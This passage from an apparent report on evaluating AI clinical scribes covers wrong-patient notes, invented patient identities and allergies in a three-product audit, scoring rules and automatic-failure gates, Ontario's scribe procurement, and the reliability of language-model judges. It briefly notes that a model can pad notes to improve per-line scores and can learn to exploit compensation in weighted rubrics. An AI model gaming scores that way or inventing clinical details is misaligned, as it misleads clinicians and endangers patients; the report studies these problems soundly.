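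Misplaced notes appear to be more common and much harder to notice. *Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches* (2011) reports that 0.5% of notes in one electronic record system were filed under the wrong patient, and 0.3% were after the researchers added a pop-up window. Clinicians had discovered only about a tenth of these errors. At those rates, a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year would misplace 300 to 500 and discover 30 to 50 of them.

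These estimates are old and imprecise, and the margin of error on the first runs from 0.2% to 1.7%. They also can't be compared directly with the figures for orders, which leave out unnoticed mistakes. Still, misplaced notes could plausibly escape attention. When someone acts on an order, a technician or the patient may object, but a misplaced note has no effect until someone reads it, and by then the reader may have no reason to doubt it.

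*Comparing representations of long clinical texts* (2025) describes the research on such mismatches in modern records as limited. The paper studies whether software can identify which patient a note belongs to by using that patient's other notes. In principle, such software could warn a clinic that a note doesn't fit the chart.

Patients can also help catch errors, now that many of them can read their notes online. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) analysed survey responses from 29,656 patients. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these patients thought the mistake was serious. Notes about the wrong patient were among the most common mistakes that they called very serious. These are patients' own judgements, but a patient is unusually well qualified to say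 that a note is about someone else. Joan Reeve would know that she doesn't have diabetes, though she would have to read the note to catch the error.

AHRQ PSNet cites a study that found the rate of wrong-patient errors in outpatient clinics was almost double that in the emergency department, even though a clinic doctor sees one person at a time. This matters for AI scribes because outpatient visits are a large part of their work.

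*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, describes one way patient identity errors happen. A doctor searched for a patient, clicked on the name, and later realised that the previous patient's record was still open. A scribe that files its draft in whichever record is open would make the same mistake, even if the draft itself were faultless.

Hospital accreditation rules are meant to prevent such mistakes during care. Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have applied to the US hospitals it accredits. The first goal is that the correct patient receives the correct care at the correct time. Hospitals must use at least two identifiers for each patient, such as a record number and a telephone number, and the room number doesn't count. Newborns can't say who they are and look much alike, so they need distinct methods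 of identification, such as a name based on the mother's.

*Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (2015) reports that in each of five healthcare organisations, at least 16% of patient records had the same first and last name as another person's. A rubric criterion that checks only the name would therefore pass some notes that belong to someone else. Checking the name together with the date of birth or record number would be safer.

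Better software can also help. Weatherford and colleagues updated the US government's guidance on patient identification and now strongly recommend showing the patient's photograph in the record. Two large studies had found fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was displayed. The update also dropped earlier advice to limit clinicians to one open record at a time. A randomised trial had found no benefit from the limit, and some clinicians got round it by using a colleague's login.

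### Invented patients in notes from three AI scribes

An AI scribe can also invent the patient, an identity error that a human typist would seldom make. The best evidence comes from the audit by Fox and colleagues, who sell evaluation tools but tested none of their own products in it.

They put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors playing patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the team wrote the other 40. One product produced two versions of each note, and there were 565 notes in all.

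Language models did the checking, in three steps:

1. One model read every note twelve times. Eleven readings each looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to keep.
2. Two models from different companies read each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could.
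3. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

Only 618 findings remained, in 177 notes (31.3%). The team estimates that these represent about 265 distinct errors, because several readings could report the same error. The total depends heavily on how strict the reviewing models were told to be.

In a sample of the surviving findings, a doctor on the team agreed with 20 of 21, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the team had mixed in. These checks suggest that the reported errors are mostly real, and that the models also rejected some real ones.

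Invented identity was the second-largest group of findings, after allergies and medication. Its 93 findings represent about 49 distinct errors, spread over 34 consultations and all three products. When the recording didn't make the patient's name or sex clear, the scribe often supplied one and used it throughout the note. One patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another gave his name as John Smith, and the note described him as "a 32-year-old woman".

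The products had no patient records to draw on, which made invented identities more likely. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 27.3%, because 23 notes had no other verified failure. Excluding invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. Neither figure predicts the error rate in a real clinic, where access to records would probably prevent some other errors and might not prevent every invented identity or date.

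Without records, the audit also can't show what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree about who the patient is, or how often a scribe's note ends up in the wrong chart, which is the most dangerous identity error.

The audit does show that all three products sometimes guessed when they should have left a blank. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products left a blank, so the audit doesn't measure how strong the tendency to guess is.

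### Whether every identity error deserves the top weight

In the audit, Fox and colleagues had a model rate the importance of the 93 identity findings, and it rated 49 high, 15 medium and 29 low. When the same model graded the findings against a written clinical rubric, it gave 79 the top rating, critical, which means that they could plausibly change what a clinician does or make the patient less safe. Because the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the instructions.

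The previous section's calculation, with the same harm scale, helps distinguish the cases. The 0.9 in the first row is based on the finding that clinicians discovered about a tenth of misplaced notes. The other figures are illustrative.

| Error | Survives review | Then changes care | Harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's note in Joan's chart | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 |
| Mother's penicillin allergy listed as Ann's | 0.7 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.7 |
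| "Joan" in the text of a note in Ann's chart | 0.5 | 0.005 | 40 | 0.1 |
| "Anne" for "Ann" | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.016 |

On these figures, the misplaced note is worse than the tenfold overdose, which came to 6, and it also breaches Ann's privacy. It belongs in the top class of errors. AHDI's scale arguably deducts too little for it, since a note in the wrong chart loses the same 3 points as a single mistyped chloride level.

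A wrong name in the text of a correctly filed note does far less harm, because the reader can see the right name at the top of the chart. But this depends on how the scribe connects to the clinic's records. If a busy clinician pastes the draft in by hand, the name in the text may be the only clue to where it belongs, and the clinician could file a note that says "Joan" in the chart of a real patient named Joan. The example rubric at the start assigned 5 points to a wrong name, the same as a wrong dose. That weight is reasonable for a scribe whose text is pasted in by hand, but too high for one that takes the name and the chart from the appointment.

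An invented patient sex needs its own criterion because it can mislead even a reader who has the right chart. A doctor who reads about abdominal pain in a 32-year-old woman will consider pregnancy and may order tests that make no sense for the actual patient, John Smith.

A harmless invented name may also deserve a heavy penalty, because a scribe that guesses names may guess other things. In one case from the audit, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The scribe listed a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold the drug from someone having a heart attack.

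The concern is sound, but weighting names more heavily is a poor way to address it, because a scribe that invents only a name would lose points for errors it didn't make. The rubric should instead penalise the invented allergy under a criterion for allergies, where the points can match the harm. A tester who finds invented names should also check what the scribe does with other inaudible answers.

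The wording of the criterion matters as much as its weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the patient's sex correctly, and nothing in the recording or the record reveals it. A scribe that leaves a blank gets no points, while one that guesses is right about half the time and so averages 2.5 points for doing the wrong thing. A better criterion would be "describes the patient only as the record or recording supports", which a blank satisfies. The rubric would then need a second criterion that requires the information when it is available, because otherwise a scribe could earn full marks by always leaving a blank.

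## Weighted sums, error rates and automatic failure

The effect of an error's weight depends on the rule that turns points into a verdict. An auditor can subtract the points from a fixed total, divide them by the length of the text, or apply a gate, under which one failure fails the whole text regardless of its other scores. A note with the same error at the same weight can fail under one rule and pass under another.

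### One wrong dose, two scores

AHDI offers its members two scoring methods, subtraction and division. In the subtraction method, the auditor starts each document at 100 and takes off the usual points for each error, such as 3 for a critical one. In the division method, the auditor adds up the same points, divides the total by the number of lines reviewed, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. The recommended pass mark is 98 for both.

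Suppose a note contains one wrong dose and no other error.

| Length of note | Score by subtraction | Score by division |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lines | 97 (fail) | 92.5 (fail) |
| 150 lines | 97 (fail) | 98.0 (pass) |
| 206 lines | 97 (fail) | 98.5 (pass) |

In a 150-line note, the 3 points for a wrong dose equal exactly 2% of the line count, so the note just passes. Any longer note with the same wrong dose passes by a wider margin.

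AHDI lists this as a drawback of division. It also says that subtraction may misrepresent the skill of someone who types mostly long documents, because documents vary hugely in length. Both complaints are fair. Division reasonably measures how careful a typist is, since a longer document gives more chances for error. But a wrong dose is just as dangerous in a long note as in a short one, so subtraction is the better test of whether a document is fit to use.

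Division also lowers the scores of short notes sharply for small errors. Ann Reeve's note has eight lines, so a quarter-point deduction for the clumsy sentence alone would reduce its score to 96.9, and it would fail. An auditor who divides could fail an eight-line note for its grammar and pass a 150-line note that orders an overdose. Pooling many documents before dividing, as AHDI's sample worksheet does, removes most of the unfairness to short notes but makes the scoring even more lenient towards critical errors. The worksheet covers 1,309 lines and sets a stricter pass mark of 98.5, yet a typist whose only errors in those lines were six critical ones would still pass with 98.6.

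Scoring errors relative to length creates a further problem when a language model writes the text, because the model controls how long the text is. A typist has little control over length, since the doctor has already dictated the document. If a 100-line note with one wrong dose scores 97, adding 50 lines of accurate but useless history raises the score to 98. Anyone who reports a model's errors per line or per sentence should also report errors per note.

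With subtraction, three noncritical errors lower the score as much as one critical error, so a note with three misspelled names and a note with the wrong drug both score 97. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which note is dangerous.

An error that recurs throughout a document counts once on AHDI's sample score sheets. If a scribe writes "Joan" in eleven places, the note loses 3 points instead of 33, which seems right because one mistake produced all eleven. The rule is harder to defend when a wrong dose appears in both the plan and the patient's instructions, because each copy is another chance for someone to act on it.

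AHDI also recommends reviewing several reports and averaging their scores. A report with a critical error scores 97 and fails, but averaging it with a perfect report gives 98.5, which passes. Two such reports and one perfect one average 98, which also passes. This may be acceptable in a staff appraisal, which aims to decide who needs more training. But a hospital that used the average to decide whether a scribe product was safe would accept a critical error in two out of every three notes.

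### When a weight can fail a text by itself

Most rubrics for language models add points rather than deduct them. The score is a weighted sum, so a model can make up points lost on an important criterion by meeting easier ones. This is called compensation, and a model can learn to rely on it during training.

Whether a text can compensate for a failed criterion depends on the pass mark as well as the weight. The margin is the difference between a perfect score and the pass mark. If failing a criterion costs more than the margin, nothing else in the text can make up for it, and the weight acts as a gate. If it costs the same or less, a text that does well elsewhere can still pass:

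*weight > perfect score − pass mark*

In AHDI's subtraction method, a document can lose at most 2 points and still pass. A critical error subtracts 3, so a single one always fails the document. AHDI has no separate rule for automatic failure, so if an organisation lowered its pass mark to 97, one critical error would no longer be enough to fail a document.

The example rubric at the start of this report had 16 points, 5 of them for the right drug at the right dose. With a pass mark of 75%, or 12 points, a note can lose 4 points and still pass, so a note that is perfect except for the dose scores 11 and fails. Adding four sensible one-point criteria, perhaps for recording the patient's smoking, alcohol, occupation and exercise, raises the total to 20 and the pass mark to 15, without changing the weight of the dose or the percentage needed to pass. A note can now lose 5 points, so one that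 meets every criterion except the dose scores 15 and passes.

This is easy to do by accident, because rubrics tend to grow. With a percentage pass mark, a criterion can fail a text on its own only if it is worth more points than a text can lose and still pass. A developer who wants a wrong dose to fail a note would have to recheck that criterion's share of the points after adding any other. It is simpler to write a separate rule, such as "a note with the wrong dose fails", and set the pass mark to suit the other criteria. AHDI's margin has to be narrow for a critical error to fail a text on its own, and as a result three misspellings also cause a failure.

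### How Ontario approved its AI scribes

Ontario's approval of AI scribes shows what happens when an important criterion carries too little weight and failing it doesn't disqualify a vendor. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, drew up a list of approved scribes for doctors and other health professionals. Vendors first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored those that did out of 530 points. The figures in the table come from the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published in May 2026.

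| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Note formats and handling of several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

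Accuracy carried less than 4% of the points. A vendor could earn more than twice as many by accepting the agency's contract without changes.

The pass mark was 371 out of 530, and no criterion had its own minimum, so a vendor could lose up to 159 points on any combination of criteria and still pass. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still reach 407. A zero for accuracy would have been enough to fail a vendor only if accuracy had been worth more than 159 points, about eight times its actual weight.

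Presence in Ontario was worth exactly 159 points, so a vendor with none could pass only with full marks on everything else. An otherwise average vendor with no Ontario presence would have scored 269 and failed, while one with a zero for accuracy would have scored 393 and passed. In practice, the scoring nearly required a local presence but did not require accurate notes.

To test accuracy, the agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors:

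- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These may be underestimates, because the vendors produced the notes offline with nobody watching. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditors warned that a vendor could have run the recordings several times.

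The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future, and set minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the increase in weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave these matters appropriate weight. It accepted the minimum scores, but in its reply it described them as a way to emphasise security and privacy and didn't mention accuracy.

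If the agency had to choose one recommendation, the minimum score it chose was probably the more useful. With a pass mark of 70%, a criterion can fail a bidder on its own only if it carries more than 30% of the points. Raising the weight of accuracy from 4% to 20% would have changed the order of the bidders, but one that scored zero on accuracy could still have passed. A minimum score rules out that bidder at any weight. Higher weights would still have helped because they reward bidders for exceeding the minimum, which a minimum alone does not.

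The minimum also has to be set sensibly. A minimum of 14 out of 20 for accuracy, the same 70% as the overall pass mark, would have excluded at least one of the approved vendors, because their accuracy scores averaged 12. Rejecting every product that recorded a wrong drug would have left eight, and rejecting those with any inaccuracy would have left none. With only two recordings, a strict cutoff would also have depended partly on luck, since a product that got both drugs right might well get the next one wrong.

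A gate also needs reliable evidence. The first stage used vendors' declarations as a gate, including declarations that their products produced comprehensive notes, yet seventeen of the approved products left out key details. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' own word was the audit's most significant finding, more so than the errors in the notes. Their main concern is data security, but the argument applies equally to accuracy.

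### Whether the exact weights change the result

People who design medical examinations have argued about weights for decades. Most of the evidence comes from the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which candidates move between stations and perform a task at each one while an examiner fills in a checklist. The task might be to take a history, prescribe a drug or stitch a wound.

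Designers often weight checklist items. In the veterinary examination described in *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills*, holding the scissors correctly earns 1 point, placing the knots beside the wound earns 2 and keeping everything sterile earns 3. Frank (2006), in *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, notes that doctors who devise checklists often disagree about the items and their weights.

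Much of the research suggests that the results do not depend heavily on whose opinion the designers used to set the weights. *Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE* (2014) summarises earlier work as showing that such weights may not appreciably affect an examination's reliability (how consistent its scores are) or validity (how well they reflect what it is supposed to measure). Some researchers have concluded that examiners should spend their time on something other than weighting.

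Homer et al. (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, objected that these studies looked at whole groups of candidates and could miss changes for individuals. They rescored the results of a 13-station final-year medical examination without the weights. In the original scheme, for example, asking about the strain on a patient's carer earned up to 4 points, and washing hands earned up to 2. In the simple scheme, every item earned 1 point or none.

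The overall pass rate was almost the same with the weights (88.9%) as without them (89.7%). But the result changed for eight candidates (3%), of whom five passed only without the weights and three passed only with them. Candidates who didn't pass had to sit 12 more stations. Reliability was also almost identical, at 0.69 with the weights and 0.68 without. The weighted checklist scores agreed slightly better with the examiners' overall grades.

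Homer and colleagues emphasise that about 30% of borderline candidates got a different result. This figure comes from assuming that a tenth of the candidates were borderline and that all eight changes fell among them, so it is the same 3% expressed as a share of a smaller group. The simple scheme also removed credit for partly completed tasks, so the weights may not account for all eight changes. The study still supports the conclusion that reasonable changes in weights rarely affect a clear pass or fail but can decide a close case.

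Weights make little difference in these examinations partly because scores on different items tend to be correlated. A candidate who prescribes well usually takes a good history too, so most ways of adding up the marks rank candidates similarly. Draper and colleagues' study found a weak link between ratings and serious errors, which suggests that clinical notes written by language models may not follow this pattern.

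In an invented comparison, two scribes each write 100 notes. Scribe A gets the dose wrong in four notes and makes no other mistakes. Scribe B never gets a dose wrong, but every note has one ungrammatical sentence. The first two rows of the table use the 16-point example rubric and its equally weighted version. The last row uses the illustrative expected costs from earlier in the report, 6 for each wrong dose and 0.008 for each ungrammatical sentence.

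| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, equal points | 99.5% | 87.5% |
| Average score, dose weighted 5 to 1 | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Notes with a critical error | 4 | 0 |
| Total expected harm | 24 | 0.8 |

Scribe A is 30 times as dangerous, yet it has the higher average under both sets of weights. Giving the dose five times the weight of the grammar only narrows the gap. Because the wrong dose appears in only one note in 25, the dose would need a weight above 25 for Scribe B to score higher.

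This suggests that studies of weighting find small effects partly because the weights they compare are usually close together. A range from 1 to 3, or from 1 to 5, is much narrower than the range of possible harms. If the points for each error matched its expected harm, adding them up would make sense, because the total would be the expected harm from the whole set of notes. Compensation does damage when important errors carry too few points, because a few points for good grammar can then cancel the penalty for an overdose.

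Very large weights leave the other criteria with almost no effect on the average. If a rubric deducts 750 points for a wrong dose and 1 for every other error, the average is hardly more than a count of wrong doses. It would be clearer to count the wrong doses separately.

### Examinations that fail a candidate for one dangerous act

Some clinical examinations do use gates. *The Storm Within*, a study of first-year nursing students at OsloMet, a university in Norway, describes an examination in which students needed 60% at every station. Certain acts also meant automatic failure, including breaking sterile technique in a way that could cause an infection and giving an injection without checking the drug or the patient's identity. A student who did either had to repeat the whole examination, however well the rest had gone. In the veterinary examination, by contrast, sterile technique was a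 3-point item.

The acts on such lists can be ordinary lapses. *Developing physiotherapy student safety skills in readiness for clinical placement* describes an examination that students failed if they scored less than 5 out of 10 or breached safe practice, for instance by leaving the brakes off the bed.

The most detailed account, Buckendahl and Davis-Becker's *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors* (2012), covers four practical examinations that several US states use to license dentists. Candidates filled real patients' teeth, and did root canal treatment and fitted crowns on artificial teeth in a manikin. Three examiners independently marked each piece of work, and an error counted only if at least two recorded it. One critical error, such as leaving decay in the tooth, meant failure. Candidates could pass with some minor errors, except in the root canal examination,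 where every error was critical.

About 500 candidates took each examination in 2009.

| Examination | Pass rate | Failures that involved a critical error | Failures with one critical error and no other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam filling | 97% | 81% | 25% |
| Composite filling | 99% | 100% | 43% |
| Root canal | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Crown | 92% | 92% | 8% |

The percentages for the composite filling and root canal examinations are each based on only a handful of people. The crown examination, with roughly 40 failures, is more informative. Nearly everyone who failed it had made a critical error, but only 8% had made a critical error and no other errors. Most of the others had also made minor errors, though the figures don't show whether the minor errors alone would have been enough to fail them.

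A 1987 study cited by Buckendahl and Davis-Becker found something similar in a written examination for specialists in internal medicine. Candidates who chose dangerous answers also did badly on the rest of the paper. In such cases an automatic-failure rule seldom changes the result, because those candidates would have failed on their total score anyway. It changes the result when a dangerous error appears in otherwise excellent work. That is rare among dentists, on these figures, but seems to be common among AI scribes, whose notes often earn high ratings despite their errors.

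Negative points are a compromise between a gate and an ordinary weight. In the simulated cases of a US medical licensing examination, scoring deducted points for dangerous actions. A candidate who ordered one lost marks already earned elsewhere, so compensating for the error was harder but still possible in principle.

### The case against gates

Buckendahl and Davis-Becker call it "perilous" to pass or fail someone on a few items. A single item marked right or wrong is a very unreliable measure, and a gate puts as much weight on it as on the whole examination. They also warn that experts can become too attached to small parts of their own field and that licensing boards would generally rather fail a competent candidate than pass a dangerous one, both of which lead to too many gates.

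When points are subtracted using AHDI's list, a trivial error in a chloride level is enough to fail an otherwise perfect report. Losing 3 points on a longer scale would be slightly unfair, but letting the same error decide whether the report passes makes the verdict misleading.

Automatic failure also discards information. A note with one wrong dose and a note with ten serious errors both fail, so a developer who fixes nine of the ten sees no improvement in the result. The result also doesn't show what went wrong. This may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to file a note, but it makes the result a poor guide for improving the software.

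The hardest objection to answer is that a gate can make one disputed judgement decisive. Examiners vary in strictness. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 442 sittings of an 18-station examination for doctors who had trained abroad and wanted to work in Britain, and found that differences between examiners accounted for about 16% of the variation in station scores. Designers of these examinations rely on such differences largely balancing out over many stations, since a candidate who meets a harsh examiner at one will probably meet a lenient one at another, but with a gate, one harsh examiner's judgement can fail a candidate regardless of the other scores.

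The same thing happens with judges of clinical notes, and it gets worse as the number of gated criteria grows. If a judge wrongly reports a critical error 2% of the time on each gated criterion, 2% of faultless notes fail when there is one such criterion. When there are ten, 18% fail, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

Under the dental examiners' rule, which requires two of three judges to agree, far fewer faultless notes fail. If the judges err independently, the false alarm rate on each gate falls from 2% to about 0.1%, and with ten gates only about 1% of faultless notes fail. But three runs of the same language model are not independent, because whatever causes an error in one run may well cause the same error in the others.

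Judges may apply a gate even when the rubric doesn't include one. *Using cultural historical activity theory to reflect on the sociocultural complexities* describes interviews with examiners at a medical school. Most said that students had to practise safely to pass, although the marking sheet had no such criterion. Some departed from the sheet when judging a student's performance. An unwritten gate has all the drawbacks of a written one, and candidates also can't find out what it is or whether the next examiner applies it.

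### Choosing which failures should be decisive

Buckendahl and Davis-Becker suggest asking whether an error can be corrected. A dentist who shapes a cavity poorly can usually fix it, so a candidate who does this should only lose points, but a dentist who drills the wrong tooth can't put back what was removed. They use this test to question some entries on the examination's list of automatic failures. For example, a candidate fails for an unreadable X-ray, when a dentist in practice would probably just take another.

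For clinical notes, the test should be whether the doctor is likely to notice an error, because they can correct any error in a draft before signing it. A blank is easier to notice than a wrong dose, so by this test a wrong dose should cause automatic failure, while a blank should usually just lead to a deduction. AHDI puts both in its critical class, so either one fails the document when errors are scored by subtraction.

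Minimum scores for groups of criteria are a gentler option. Many medical schools require students to pass a certain number of stations as well as reach a total score, and *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (2021) explains that this is usually meant to limit compensation. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021), for instance, requires a pass in at least two-thirds of the stations, so a student who fails half of them can't make up for it by excelling at the rest.

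A rubric for clinical notes could group its criteria in the same way, with separate minimums for medication, identity and the plan. If each group had several criteria, one disputed judgement would be less likely to fail a note. The level of each minimum would still need a reason. Homer (2023), in *Setting defensible minimum stations passed standards in OSCE-type assessments*, observes that medical schools typically fix the minimum number of stations passed in advance, with little justification. A group minimum also allows good scores on some criteria to offset failures on others in the same group. If four of the five medication criteria were about layout and completeness, a note with the wrong dose could still pass the group.

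A few errors therefore warrant their own gate: the wrong patient's chart, the wrong drug, or a dose that could do serious harm. An evaluator can keep the information a gate discards by reporting the score with the gate result. Ann Reeve's note would then receive "failed: wrong patient, wrong dose; 5 of 16 points". If the developer fixed the name but not the dose, the result would be "failed: wrong dose; 10 of 16 points", which records the improvement and still keeps the note out of Reeve's chart.

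## How far the score depends on the judge

A verdict such as "failed: wrong dose" depends on the judge being right about the dose. To give a text a severity-weighted score, a judge must decide whether each suspected error is real and which severity class it belongs to. Judges disagree about both. Language-model judges also tend to miss omissions in the text.

### Whether something counts as an error

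Fox and colleagues tested how much the reviewer's instructions affected the results of their audit of three AI scribes. They took 115 of the 565 notes, in which a model had reported 1,295 possible errors. During the audit, the same model had reviewed these under a strict instruction to reject a reported error if it reasonably could or was in doubt. Grounds for rejection included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified inference and lack of clinical importance.

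The team then had the model review the same 1,295 reports with the same notes and transcripts, but this time told it to be lenient. They asked it to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
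| Second model, from another company, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the first model's verdict changed on 902 of the possible errors, always from rejecting to accepting. The choice of model also mattered, but much less than the instruction. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreak barely changed the first model's count.

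Suppose Ann Reeve's scribe had put the kidney test under "History" instead of "Plan". A strict judge can decide this isn't an error because the test is in the note, while a lenient judge would want it moved. In the experiment, the strict judge accepted 4.3% of reports about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient judge accepted 88.5%.

No independent answer key exists to show which standard is right. The clinicians who checked samples from the audit seem closer to the lenient standard, since they also accepted the errors that the models had rejected. But they accepted almost every reported error they were shown, so they may have been inclined to agree.

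Published error rates therefore mean little without the instructions given to the judge. If one company reports errors in 28% of its notes and another reports errors in 97%, their products could be equally good. Fox and colleagues cite a similar result from *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026). Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a documentation company, reduced the rate of flagged content on one set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

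Strictness also changes which kinds of error seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three audits by human reviewers, but only 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Their strict reviewers accepted 32.2% of the possible dose errors as real, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A judge can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a fact belonged in the note is often a matter of opinion, and the strict instruction favours rejecting arguable errors. The audit therefore doesn't show that scribes rarely leave things out.

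A buyer can avoid some of this by having one judge grade every product under the same instruction, but the choice of instruction can still affect the comparison. Under the strict review, the share of possible errors accepted was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient review, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes swapped places. The same scribe ranked best under both reviews, so that result is more trustworthy than the order of the other two.

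### How severe the error is

Fox and colleagues defined three grades of error severity. Critical errors could change care or make the patient less safe, supporting errors only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral errors do none of these. A judge who can't decide between two grades should choose the less severe one.

Models graded the errors first. Two clinicians then graded samples without seeing the models' grades.

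| Clinician | Errors graded | Same grade as the models | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team, errors from a test set of omissions | 20 | 14 (70%) | 4 lower, 2 higher |
| Same physician, errors from the audit | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 higher |
| Independent clinician, other errors from the audit | 12 | 9 (75%) | 3 lower |

No disagreement was larger than one grade, but the scale has only three grades, and a disagreement between the top two can decide whether a note passes.

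Suppose the doctor tells Ann Reeve to stop taking ramipril and get help if her face or lips swell, and the scribe leaves this out of an otherwise perfect note. One judge calls the omission critical because the note is missing a safety warning. Another calls it noncritical because Ann heard the warning herself. On AHDI's scale, the note fails with a 97 from the first judge but passes with a 99 from the second.

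Such differences don't necessarily average out over many notes. If a critical error deducts 3 points and a supporting error deducts 1, each change between these grades moves the total by 2 points. In the audit samples, the team's physician raised four of 20 errors from supporting to critical, which would add 8 points to the deductions. The independent clinician lowered three of 12 from critical to supporting, which would remove 6 points. At these rates, over 100 errors, the physician's deductions would be about 40 points above the models' and the independent clinician's about 50 below. The samples are too small to show that either clinician is generally harsh or lenient.

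A steeper scale makes the score depend more on the judge. If a critical error deducted 10 points instead of 3, each change of grade would move the score by 9 points. Heavy weights for dangerous errors may still be right, but they make it more important to define "critical error" carefully.

Written definitions seem to help judges agree. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two models grade the importance of 171 facts without definitions. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 52 facts that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical. With the definitions, a different pair of models reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger, partly different set of facts. The change of models and facts may explain some of the improvement, but a repeat of the original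 test design with the definitions still gave a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56.

The definitions also made the grading harsher. One model classed 51% of 472 facts as critical without the definitions and 64% with them. Two hospitals could therefore each grade errors consistently under their own definitions and still give the same notes quite different scores.

### Whether overall ratings are more reliable

Overall ratings don't require the evaluator to classify errors, but their reliability varies greatly. Walker and colleagues (2017) found the near-zero correlation between PDQI-9 marks mentioned earlier and concluded that the score was not useful for evaluating emergency department notes.

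A newer version of the scale, designed for summaries written by language models, has been much more reliable. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, the PDSQI-9, which keeps most of the older scale's items and adds two, on citations and stigmatising language. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of summaries of real patient records. The reliability of their ratings was 0.867, where 1 is perfect.

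Training probably explains part of the improvement. Three senior physicians rated example cases and used them to teach the others in a live session. The raters then practised, discussed their disagreements, and had to agree on three more cases before they started. A hospital that gives its doctors the form without this training shouldn't expect the same result.

The figure of 0.867 also overstates how far a reader can trust one physician's rating, for three reasons:

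- It measures the reliability of the average of several raters, which is higher than that of one. If the average covers five to seven raters, the standard conversion gives a single rater a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.
- It ignores consistent differences in strictness. If one physician always gave exactly one mark less than another, this measure would treat them as agreeing perfectly, although many more summaries would miss a pass mark under the stricter physician.
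- The summaries varied widely in quality by design. Half came from models that had received only instructions to introduce flaws, and raters agree more easily when some of the texts are plainly bad.

The physicians' thoroughness scores also varied more as the source notes got longer. To judge thoroughness, a reader has to remember what the notes contain and notice what the summary leaves out, which is harder with longer notes.

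### Why judges overlook omissions

The judge can check a phrase in the note, such as "ramipril 25 mg", by looking it up in the transcript. If the note leaves out the kidney test, every line in it may still be correct, and nothing in it prompts the judge to look for a test. To catch the omission, the judge has to start from the transcript and check whether each important fact is in the note.

Language models may find omissions particularly hard to detect because they process text by relating its pieces to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate. Fox and colleagues take this explanation from Fu and colleagues (2025), whose *AbsenceBench* tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a document. Models did better when a marker showed where the text had been. Markers can't help a judge of clinical notes, because anyone who could place one would already have found the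 omission.

To measure the problem, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair contained all the important facts from the consultation, and the other was the same note with a single error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. They built the answer key from the transcripts because doctors' notes were not reliable enough. By their strict standard, all 98 doctors' notes they checked differed from the transcripts in at least one important way.

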